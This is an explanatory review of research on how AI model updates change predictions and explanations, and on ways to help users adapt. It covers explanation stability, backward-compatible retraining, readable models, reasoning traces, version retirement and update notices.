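Wang and Yin argue that the changes in their study were so conspicuous that the effects they measured are probably upper limits. If adoption didn't change here, it is unlikely to change when an update alters the explanations more subtly. This argument is plausible for people with little experience of a system, but less convincing for experts who have used one for a year. Wang and Yin themselves warn against applying the results to doctors making life-or-death decisions.

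### Highlighting what changed, and why

A new model's explanation may be unfamiliar because the model uses a real pattern that people don't know about, and users would then be wrong to trust the model less. To prevent this, Wang and Yin propose that developers highlight the parts of an explanation that have changed and tell users why they changed. For example, a lender might read that income has replaced credit score as a main reason for a decision because the new training data include more borrowers with short credit histories.

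No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to have tested whether it helps to highlight how a model's explanations changed. The demonstrations by Solomon and colleagues come closest, but they compared two versions' behavior, not their explanations. If people do take a larger change as a sign of a larger improvement, highlighting changes would increase their confidence even when the model had not improved.

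Several methods can already find what to highlight:

- *ReasonX* (2026) compares the rules that two small decision trees give for the same person. When its developers trained the trees on different halves of a dataset about income, some of the first tree's advice on how to get a different result no longer fully held for the second.
- *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) covers updates meant to make a model fairer. It keeps the changes small and produces a description of how the new model differs from the old one as part of the training.
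- The method of Hemmat and Fatemi lists the features that gained or lost influence, but their own checks show that the list can mislead. In their tests on random forests, a common type of model, the changes in influence added up to a figure that missed the actual change in the model's score by about 30 points on average, when the changes themselves totalled only about 36. A user couldn't treat the list as a breakdown of why the score had moved.

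Explaining why the reasons changed is harder. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that setting an old explanation beside a new one can't do this. In its hypothetical example, a medical chatbot recommends urgent care in 90% of emergencies until its developer instructs it to reason step by step, after which the figure drops to 20%. A comparison might show that the chatbot now gives more weight to words such as "mild" and less to "chest pain", but it wouldn't establish that the new instruction caused this change.

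For that, they want developers to check that the same difference doesn't appear after an irrelevant change to the model, and that reversing the difference restores the old behaviour. This would help an auditor investigating an accident. Someone using the chatbot mainly needs to know that it has become worse at recognising emergencies, and a comparison of the two versions' answers would show that directly.

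Language models can also describe their own behaviour, but these descriptions could go out of date after an update. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that when models trained to explain themselves were trained further on other material, their explanations shifted along with their behaviour. This is encouraging, but the study did not test whether users noticed or understood the change.

### Keeping explanations stable

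Explanations can also change when nothing important about the model has. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) compared popular methods for explaining models and found that the explanations were notably less stable than the models' predictions. More accurate models didn't have more stable explanations.

In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), Meyer, Ley and colleagues measured how much explanations change when a developer retrains a model. One of their datasets covered 9,871 loan applicants. They trained a small neural network on it, added a little random noise to the training data, and trained the network again from the same starting point. They compared the three most influential features for each applicant before and after retraining.

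| Explanation method | Top three features kept, with the same direction of effect | Applicants for whom all three matched |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 51% | 7% |
| LIME | 63% | 18% |
| SHAP | 64% | 19% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% |

Wang and Yin used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The 64% for SHAP is close to the agreement of 0.5 to 0.6 in their medium-similarity groups, though Wang and Yin used simpler models and two features instead of three. Routine retraining could therefore change the reasons about as much as in those groups, and a tool that highlighted every change would flag most applicants.

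The models and the retraining were of the same kind throughout, so the large differences in the table come from the explanation methods. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that any claim that a model's explanations are stable must name the method that produced them. If the explanations change after an update, a developer should check them with another method before telling users that the model now works differently.

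Reasons that change with the model also affect the people a decision is about. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that her low salary was the main reason for her rejection. She gets a better-paid job, but by then the lender has updated the model, and her credit score has become the main reason. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) presents a way to revise advice about what to change in small steps each time the model is updated.

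A developer can instead train the new model so that its reasons change less. Meyer and colleagues derive a limit on how far a neural network's parameters can move when the developer continues training it on new data:

Change in parameters ≤ √(L × d ÷ γ) + C

Here L is how sensitive the old model is to small changes in its inputs, d is the distance between the old and new data, and C is a small constant. The developer can most easily adjust γ, the strength of weight decay, which is a penalty on large parameters during training. Keeping the change in parameters small limits how much the explanations can change.

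The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On life expectancy data, the average change in saliency scores after retraining fell from 0.295 without weight decay to 0.150 with a little and 0.003 with more. Some of that drop may reflect smaller scores overall, but lists of the top five features on the loan data also became more stable. Smoother models also had steadier explanations. Continuing to train the old model changed the parameters less than half as much as training from scratch, but it changed the saliency scores only slightly less.

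Other researchers build stability into the goal of training. Matsuno (2024), in *Backward Compatibility in Attributive Explanation and Enhanced Model Training Method*, scores an update by how well the old and new lists of influential features agree, and trains the new model to score higher. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) offers a similar score for a whole series of versions. Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, does this for decision trees, where the explanation is the rule that a case satisfies, such as "income below $40,000 and credit score above 650". The new tree minimises:

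(average prediction error) + λ × (average change in the rules, on cases the old tree got right)

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary retraining. Across ten datasets, higher values kept the rules more similar but lost more of the update's accuracy gain. Small values kept nearly all of the gain.

Suzuki measured changes in the rules in several ways. When the measure counted how far the cut-offs moved, for example from $40,000 to $55,000, the compatibility score usually rose as well, so the new tree made fewer new errors. When it counted only which features appeared in the rules, the score rose less often. A list of top features, like the one Wang and Yin showed, could therefore stay the same while the cut-offs moved and new errors appeared.

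Stable explanations are useful only if they are still true of the new model. If the readmission system had begun to rely on postcodes, an explanation that still gave heart failure as the reason would hide the change from the doctor. Suzuki's method avoids this problem because its rules are the model itself. A method such as SmoothGrad might look stable partly because it averages away real differences.

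Suzuki worries that users may not fully trust an update whose explanations differ a lot from the old ones, and notes that nobody has yet tested with users whether keeping the explanations similar helps. Wang and Yin's results support this worry only when the new reasons make less sense than the old ones, since people preferred the change when the old reasons were irrelevant.

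## Whether a readable model makes an update easier to follow

A user who reads the rules of a decision tree is reading the model itself, so she doesn't depend on a separate explanation that may be unstable or false. This makes readable models look like a natural answer to the problem of updates. The argument for them runs as follows:

1. The user can read the model from input to output.
2. So she can predict what it will output for a given case.
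3. So when the developer updates it, she can see which outputs have changed.
4. So she can adjust when she relies on it.

There is good evidence that people can predict the outputs of a very small model, but much less that this helps them decide when to rely on it.

### An update that moves one threshold

Suppose a hospital uses a rule that predicts readmission within 30 days for patients who are 75 or older and have already been in hospital in the past year. An update lowers the age to 70. A doctor who reads both versions can see that the prediction has changed only for patients aged 70 to 74 with an admission in the past year, who are now predicted to return. Because the predictions for her other patients are the same, she also knows that the update made no new errors among them, which a change log built from test cases can't guarantee.

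But she can't tell from the rule whether the new predictions are right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of every 1,000 patients fall in the changed group and 40 of them return. The update then fixes 40 errors and makes 20 new ones, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. If only 20 of them returned, the same change to the rule would lower accuracy by two points.

Let old(x) and new(x) be the two predictions for patient x, and y(x) what actually happens to her. Then:

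Changed output: old(x) ≠ new(x)

New error: old(x) = y(x) and new(x) ≠ y(x)

Reading both versions tells the doctor what each model outputs for a case x, old(x) and new(x), but not the correct answer, y(x). The doctor needs some belief about y(x) to know where the AI errs, so someone can be very good at predicting a model's outputs and still be poor at predicting its errors.

The feature that separates right predictions from wrong ones may not appear in the rule. Suppose the 20 patients who stay out of hospital are those with someone at home to care for them, and the doctor has learned to trust the old rule on such patients. All 20 new errors then fall in a group where she trusts the rule, and she can't see this from the new rule because it doesn't include home care. By the measure Eyuboglu and colleagues used for change logs, a perfect list of the changed outputs would explain only about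 a tenth of the inconsistency between the two versions.

The list is still useful. The doctor can look again at 60 patients and keep her habits for the other 940.

### Predicting what the model will output

Real models are usually more complicated than this rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how well people can follow a slightly larger one. In four experiments, 3,800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants saw eight features of each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. In the first experiment, the model used either two of these features or all eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. The two-feature formula was:

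Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers chose apartments that both models priced nearly the same, and rounded the models' prices so that everyone saw the same ones. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw the model's prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, while those who could see the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

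Seeing what an update has changed is harder than predicting one output, because the user has to compare two formulas over many cases. Suppose an update cut the value of a bathroom to $300,000 and raised the value of a square foot to $1,100. A user could work out with algebra that the predicted price rises for apartments with more than 500 square feet per bathroom and falls for those with less. If eight values changed at once, few people could tell by looking which apartments' predicted prices would rise and which would fall.

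Users may also remember the old version imperfectly, as most of Wang and Yin's participants did, or remember it too well. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had seen the two-feature formula gave estimates close to the model's price before seeing it, probably because they had learned the formula. After an update, such users might keep using the old formula. Developers can reduce both problems by showing the two versions together.

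### Catching the model's mistakes

The apartment experiments also measured joint performance by comparing people's final estimates with the real prices. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model made more accurate estimates than people without one. But those who could read the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's output. Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model's prices were more accurate than their adjusted ones.

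To test whether people could catch large mistakes, the researchers added apartments with too many bathrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. Another was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both models priced at about $1.5 million. The table shows whether people who could read the formula corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't.

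| Experiment | People | What was different | Did readers of the formula correct the price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

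Results for the two-bathroom apartment were less consistent. In the first two experiments, people departed from the model's price by similar amounts whether or not they could read its formula, but those who could read it gave estimates further from the true price. People with no model gave the most accurate estimates on this apartment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so many numbers that they missed the odd layout. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula also guessed the model's inflated price accurately, and they may then have stuck too closely to that guess. The fourth experiment didn't ask for guesses and the effect remained, so the guesses can't be the whole cause.

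After an update, a user who studies the new formula could similarly pay less attention to the patient or apartment in front of her. The third and fourth experiments suggest asking people for their own estimate first and marking unusual cases, both of which are easy to do. A developer could also mark cases where the old and new versions disagree. The experiments didn't test this, but it only requires running both versions, so it would work equally well for a model nobody can read.

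The researchers learned more from the formula than their participants did. They saw that $350,000 per bathroom was too much for a small apartment, and designed cases that the model would get wrong for this reason. Someone who knows the subject and has time to look for failures may find them by reading the model. A developer deciding whether to ship an update is closer to that position than a user working through cases.

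### Explanations and wrong answers

For models too large to read, developers offer explanations of single outputs. Studies of these explanations are also relevant to readable models. Fok and Weld (2023) note in *In Search of Verifiability* that earlier experiments found no significant difference between the decisions people made with readable models and those they made with models that had explanations added afterwards.

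In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations improve how well a person and an AI perform together when the two are about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, each group had about 100 people. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

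For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when an expert wrote them. In the beer and law tasks, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. With the book reviews, explanations seemed to help slightly when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot its mistakes there.

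In a sample of participants' comments, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlighted words to skim the reviews. An explanation can help someone accept a right output or reject a wrong one. A survey by Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, finds that researchers have concentrated on encouraging trust and neglected the value of distrust. But after an update, users most need help rejecting outputs they used to accept.

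### Explanations compared with outcomes

Users can also learn about a model by finding out whether it was right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this outcome feedback with explanations. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples without help, then saw an AI's prediction for each and revised their own. Depending on the group, they also saw a chart of the features that most influenced the AI's predictions overall, a similar chart for that couple's prediction, or no chart. Half of the groups learned the true outcome after each couple.

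The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

Weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) ÷ (AI's prediction − first prediction)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its prediction. The table gives a 95% interval for each effect, in standard deviations. A negative effect on error means joint performance improved.

| What people received | Weight of advice, experiment 1 | Weight of advice, experiment 2 | Error, experiment 1 | Error, experiment 2 |
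|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 | −0.27 to −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.06 |
| Chart for the whole model | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.12 |
| Chart for each couple | −0.004 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 | −0.15 to 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.12 |

The charts had no reliable effect on trust and no detectable effect on accuracy. Seeing outcomes clearly raised trust but improved accuracy only a little, and the improvement was statistically significant only in the first experiment. One reason for the small gain is that seeing outcomes also made people react more strongly in both directions. The share of predictions that went further than the AI's advice rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People who had followed the AI and ended up with a worse answer were more likely to go against it afterwards.

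With only ten scored couples, participants had little chance to learn where the AI erred. A user who sees months of outcomes could learn much more, as players did in the box-sorting game. But the overreactions suggest that someone who sees a new error soon after an update may start rejecting outputs that are still correct.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Explanations reduce overreliance in some tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

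The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, and a later analysis found that it also improved accuracy. The researchers then made the explanation harder to check by writing the route out as a list of directions. People who saw this list accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. Another group of 15 people saw a route that turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

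Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by arguing that people check an answer if checking takes much less effort than solving the problem and a right answer is worth enough to them. In a small maze, finding the exit is easy anyway, so the route saves little work. In line with this explanation, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned 1 cent.

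These results are easier to reconcile with the studies that found no benefit if, as Fok and Weld argue, an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed this. In the five where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no clear benefit of this kind. Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the studies, so the perfect split may partly reflect how they classified them. But the distinction fits the experiments above, because a person can check a route through a maze by tracing it but can't use a formula for apartment prices to check what an apartment sold for.

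A readable readmission rule is like the apartment formula in this respect. The doctor can quickly confirm that a patient is 72 and has been in hospital before, and she might catch a wrong date of birth, but she can't confirm that the patient will return. Reading both versions of the rule makes it quicker to find the patients she should reconsider, but it doesn't make judging each one any easier.

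The developer could supply the missing error information by checking the new predictions for the changed group against past records. In the example above, the doctor would learn that the new prediction is right for 40 of the 60 patients aged 70 to 74 with an earlier admission. The doctor would then have both the exact boundary of a readable rule and the kind of error information that Cabrera and colleagues gave people about an AI whose workings they couldn't see.

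The idea that a readable model makes an update easier to follow remains a proposal, because each of these experiments used one fixed model. No published study seems to have updated a readable model while people were using it and measured how well they adapted. Wang and Yin came closest, but their updates introduced no new errors.

### The reasoning that language models show

Nobody can fully trace how a large language model turns an input into an output, and methods for comparing the internals of two versions are still experimental. But many chatbots show some reasoning before their answers, and users might catch an updated model's new errors by reading it, if they can tell good reasoning from bad. This reasoning may not accurately show how the model reached its answer, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries of it.

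In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were mostly too hard for them. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were right, four of which were. Each group had 25 people. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's other results.

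| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. This doesn't fit well with their conclusion that reasoning persuades people without informing them. Only the arguments for and against made people noticeably more likely to reject wrong answers. However, with about 200 judgements per group, even the largest difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

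People do better when they can follow the problem. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's reasoning on tasks such as school maths, and showed it to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of examples that had none. With reasoning that began with a plan, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, yet slightly more people preferred it. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The results still give developers another reason not to choose a format by asking users which they like.

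People miss omissions in an AI's reasoning more often than contradictions or invented details. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to read an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Participants reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% where it included invented details, but in only 39% where it left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of sound examples. Omissions were the most common fault in unaltered AI reasoning.

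Confident phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, while their stated trust stayed the same. An update that made a chatbot sound more certain could therefore make its mistakes harder to catch, even if its accuracy didn't change, and a survey of users' trust might not reveal the problem.

A small study in *LLM4Trust* (2026) is more encouraging about explanations. Twenty volunteers were about 29% more accurate on 12 questions when they had a language model's step-by-step explanations. But this doesn't show that they could recognise wrong explanations, because if most of the explanations supported right answers, people could have gained this much by believing them.

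Links to sources may be more useful than reasoning for that purpose. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a language model. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits the maze results, because a source gives the user something outside the model to check the answer against. That would be true for any version of the model, although none of these language model studies included an update.

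## Choosing between explaining a change, limiting it and keeping the old version

A developer who knows that an update makes new errors can tell users about them, retrain the model to make fewer of them, or keep the old version available. An organisation that rents its model from a company such as OpenAI has fewer options, because it usually can't retrain the model and the company decides when to withdraw the old version. No experiment seems to have compared how well people and the AI perform together after an update under each of these options. Most of the evidence is about how models behave and what companies and their customers do.

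### Three objections to explaining an update

In their study with the box-sorting game, Bansal and colleagues raised three objections to retraining users through explanations. Updates may come too often, each may change more than a person can learn, and a readable summary of the changes may be impossible.

Language models are now updated often. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of its Gemini Flash model within three and a half months in 2026, according to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results. If each version had come with an explanation, anyone who relied on Gemini Flash would have had a new one to read about once a month.

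But users who get no explanation have to relearn the model just as often, by trial and error. If updates are frequent, releasing fewer of them is therefore a better response than leaving them unexplained. Xu and Wu (2026) provide some evidence in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that skipping a version helps. They asked each of three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times per question. They counted a question as changed if the share of right answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. The table shows the results for 100 olympiad maths problems.

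| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems that improved | Problems that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +7.3 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −4.1 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 straight to GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.2 | 10 | 5 |

A customer who installed both updates saw 47 changes, counting a problem twice if it changed twice. A customer who skipped GPT-5.5 saw 15, because many of the changes cancelled out. The tests of specialist knowledge and instruction following showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

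The second objection, that there may be too many changes to learn, applies mainly to logs that users have to read and remember in full. A newspaper archivist, for example, needs the entry on black-and-white photographs but can ignore the one on stop signs. Software can also show an entry only when a relevant case comes up, as Cabrera and colleagues did with their warnings about woodpeckers.

The objection that a readable summary may be impossible is harder to answer. When Eyuboglu and colleagues searched for groups of images that updates had affected, the groups they found explained at most 17% of the inconsistency between versions. If an update's new errors occur in cases with nothing obvious in common, an accurate log can give little more than an overall error rate.

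Some changes, however, are easy to describe. On the instruction-following test, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking ignored small differences in format. Someone reading the answers might not notice the difference, but a program that requires an exact format could fail. One sentence in a change log would be enough for the programmer to know what to fix.

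Bansal and colleagues regard explaining a change and limiting it as complementary. A developer can limit the change so that it introduces fewer new errors, then explain those that remain.

### Training the new version to make fewer new errors

Ordinary retraining ignores which cases the old version got right, and it gave Bansal and colleagues compatibility scores as low as 0.40. To raise them, they add a penalty for new errors:

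L_c = L + λ × D

L_c is the total that training tries to make as small as possible. L is the new version's ordinary loss. For a yes-or-no prediction they use the log loss:

L = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and p is the probability the new version gives to yes. D, which the researchers call dissonance, equals the loss L on cases the old version got right and 0 on all others. The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily new errors count.

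Suppose a patient returned to hospital, and the new version had given that outcome a probability of 0.3. The ordinary loss is 1.20. If λ is 1, the loss doubles to 2.41 when the old version correctly predicted her return, and stays at 1.20 when the old version was also wrong.

If we count only right and wrong answers, each new error counts as 1 + λ ordinary errors. A developer could choose λ based on how much the errors harm users. In the box game, a new error on a box the player trusts turns a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16, so it costs her 20 cents. A fixed error earns her 4 cents, but only if she learns about it. One new error therefore cancels five fixes, so λ would be 4. The readmission update would then score worse than the old system, because for every 1,000 patients it fixes 50 errors but makes 20 new ones, which count as 100.

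A higher λ usually lowers accuracy, but the first gains in compatibility lower it only slightly. Microsoft's account of the study describes the curves of accuracy against compatibility as fairly flat over their first half, on the same datasets where ordinary retraining gave low scores. A developer who has never used the penalty can therefore probably avoid some new errors with little loss of accuracy.

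This result concerns the models alone. The compatible update in the box game did better with real players, but the researchers set its errors by hand instead of training it with the penalty. Training could also raise the average score but still leave new errors for the elderly patients, for whom the doctor relies on the system most. A developer who knows which groups users trust the system to handle could give those groups extra weight.

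Small losses can also add up over several updates. Suppose each of four updates loses 3% of the right answers that remain from the original version, and none of the lost answers returns. Users will then get only about 89% of the right answers they first learned to expect. To prevent this, the developer can calculate D against the version users know best instead of the latest one.

The penalty also requires knowing which of the old version's answers were right. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* gives the example of sepsis, which has no universally agreed definition or test. Two hospitals that defined it differently could calculate different compatibility scores for the same update.

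### Limiting change in language models

Developers often adapt a general language model to one task, such as summarising conversations, by training a small add-on called an adapter. When the general model changes, they have to train a new adapter. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found that this produces new errors even when the developer trains the adapter the same way as before.

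Their remedy is to train the new adapter a little further, using the probabilities that both versions give to each token (a word or part of a word). The model predicts a text one token at a time. Training moves its probabilities towards the new version's when it predicts the right token, and towards the old version's when it doesn't. This cut the rate of new errors by up to 40% when the researchers updated Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2.

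That figure is a best case from small models that are now old. The method also requires the probabilities that both versions give to each token, which a customer who rents a model may not get. The researchers didn't test whether users worked better with the result.

Echterhoff and colleagues go further than Bansal and colleagues. They want the new version to repeat the old one's answer even where both are wrong, because users may have learned to cope with a particular mistake. This is plausible if, say, the system always confuses two product codes and a user knows to correct them by hand. But a different wrong answer makes no difference to someone who ignores the AI's answer in such cases and does the work herself.

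*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) argues that each new category an image classifier learns narrows the gaps between the existing ones, so a small shift can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Its training method preserves those gaps, but the model may then learn the new categories less well, which might be unacceptable to a customer who wanted the update for those categories.

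Organisations that can't retrain a model still have some control over how they use it. In the study of search results, updating from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 turned correct judgements into wrong ones in 4.8% of cases with one method of obtaining the judgements and 11.5% with another. Organisations could compare such methods before switching to the new version.

### Keeping the old version

Keeping the old version protects users' habits completely, but only while the cases stay the same. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* lists several ways a medical system can get worse without being changed. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, wealthier patients may move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to ask for a test. The doctor's mental model of the system then goes out of date, and refusing an update could leave her with new errors that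 aren't in any release note.

A developer could instead run both versions and send each request to the one more likely to be right. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending the 10% of requests that looked most likely to produce new errors back to the old model. In a test on school maths problems, the better of two warning signals identified 40% of the new errors. But the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. Of the three examples they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a programming test with 164 problems. They also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse. Users would face a mixture of two models, and its errors could be harder to learn than those of either model alone.

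Customers who rent a model can often request a particular version by name, but only until its owner retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public software projects for changes that replaced a retired model and estimated that 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date.

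Kim describes these applications as having already started to fail, which goes further than the evidence. Two people who read a sample of the late replacements classed 40% as repairs to working products and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Some of the projects may not have been in use.

The effect of longer notice is also uncertain. After OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, only 13% of replacements came late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's much shorter notices. But moving off the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan. When OpenAI gave about six months' notice for an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, 97% of replacements still came late. Across 13 retirements, longer notice was associated with fewer late replacements, but the association fell just short of statistical significance.

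People using such an application may never learn that its model is no longer available. One program for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model became unavailable. Few projects prepared for subtler changes either, since only 11% of the replacements added any code that checked results. An organisation that expects a model to be retired could use the notice period to run the old and new models on its own cases, which it can't do after the shutdown.

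Requesting a version by name may not keep its behaviour exactly the same. In a small manual check, database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related one the next. *Test Before You Deploy*, which reports the check, suggests that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but random variation could also explain a single failure.

### Whom to tell, and when

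Philosopher Joshua Hatherley coined the term *update opacity* in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. Update opacity occurs when expert users can't tell, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output for the same case than an earlier version did. An ordinary explanation doesn't solve this because it covers only the current version.

Hatherley defends holding AI to a stricter standard than human experts, who also change their advice without notice. He argues that a colleague can answer questions about why she changed her mind, and that one AI system may affect millions of decisions at once. He accepts that unexplained changes cause trouble among humans too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent changes to the rules on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful.

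Update opacity can also arise when a doctor moves between hospitals. If two hospitals retrain their copies of a system on their own patients' data, the copies diverge, and a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses from the same facts. A single change log from the manufacturer wouldn't cover these local changes.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, treat the problem as one of getting usable information to the right person. The information may not exist, it may sit in a document the doctor never sees, or it may be too technical for her to use in the time she has. Telling everyone everything would make the last problem worse, so they propose a threshold. The provider measures the system in several ways when it first goes into use, for example its accuracy, its stability and its performance on particular groups. After each update the provider measures it again and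 tells users if:

Δ(m₀, mₜ) > ε

Here m₀ is the list of original measurements and mₜ is the list after the update. Δ is the distance between them, such as the sum of the absolute differences, and ε is a threshold that the provider chooses and justifies. The rule covers updates that leave the system good enough to stay in use. Larger failures require withdrawal or a new safety assessment.

Whether users hear about an update depends on what the provider measures. In the readmission example, overall accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. Suppose the old system made no errors on elderly patients, and the new one is correct for 90% of them. If the provider measures only overall accuracy, Δ is 0.03. If it also measures accuracy on elderly patients, the 0.10 drop brings Δ to 0.13. With a threshold of 0.05, the doctor hears about the update only in the second case. The provider therefore has to know in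 advance which groups matter to users.

The rule also compares every update with the original system, so it catches small changes that add up. But once the system passes the threshold, the rule requires a notice after every later update that leaves it there, even if that update changes almost nothing. Measuring from the last version users heard about would avoid these repeated notices and still catch gradual change.

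Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the idea with a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer her or monitor her. New scanner software prompts the provider to retrain the model. Its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. They suggest different information for different people:

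- The emergency doctor sees a short banner on the triage screen, saying that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. One tap shows which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction.
- The hospital's risk managers get a structured summary.
- Auditors get the full record, including the reason for the update and the test results.

A doctor who reads only the banner learns where to look but not whether to trust the system more or less. Stating the direction of the change in the first sentence would help her if she has no time to tap. She still wouldn't know whether the extra transfers are right, so the notice should also report how often they turned out to be necessary in past cases.

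Ferrario and Hatherley also want recipients to acknowledge the notice. In their example, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update fails to transfer a patient, who then deteriorates. The provider can show that its system met the rules, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that this doctor knew about the change. An acknowledgement would show who had received the notice, but not whether they understood it. The scheme is still a proposal, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to later work to test whether such notices improve decisions.

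### Guidelines and legal duties

Microsoft's guidelines for designers of AI products cover both notifying users of a change and the size of the change. *Notify users about changes* advises telling users about major model updates so that they can adjust their expectations. It warns that an update can do worse in some areas even if it is better overall, and recommends checking for new errors. Its example is a fitness tracker that has become better at counting steps on hills, but players in the box game would gain more from hearing about new errors.

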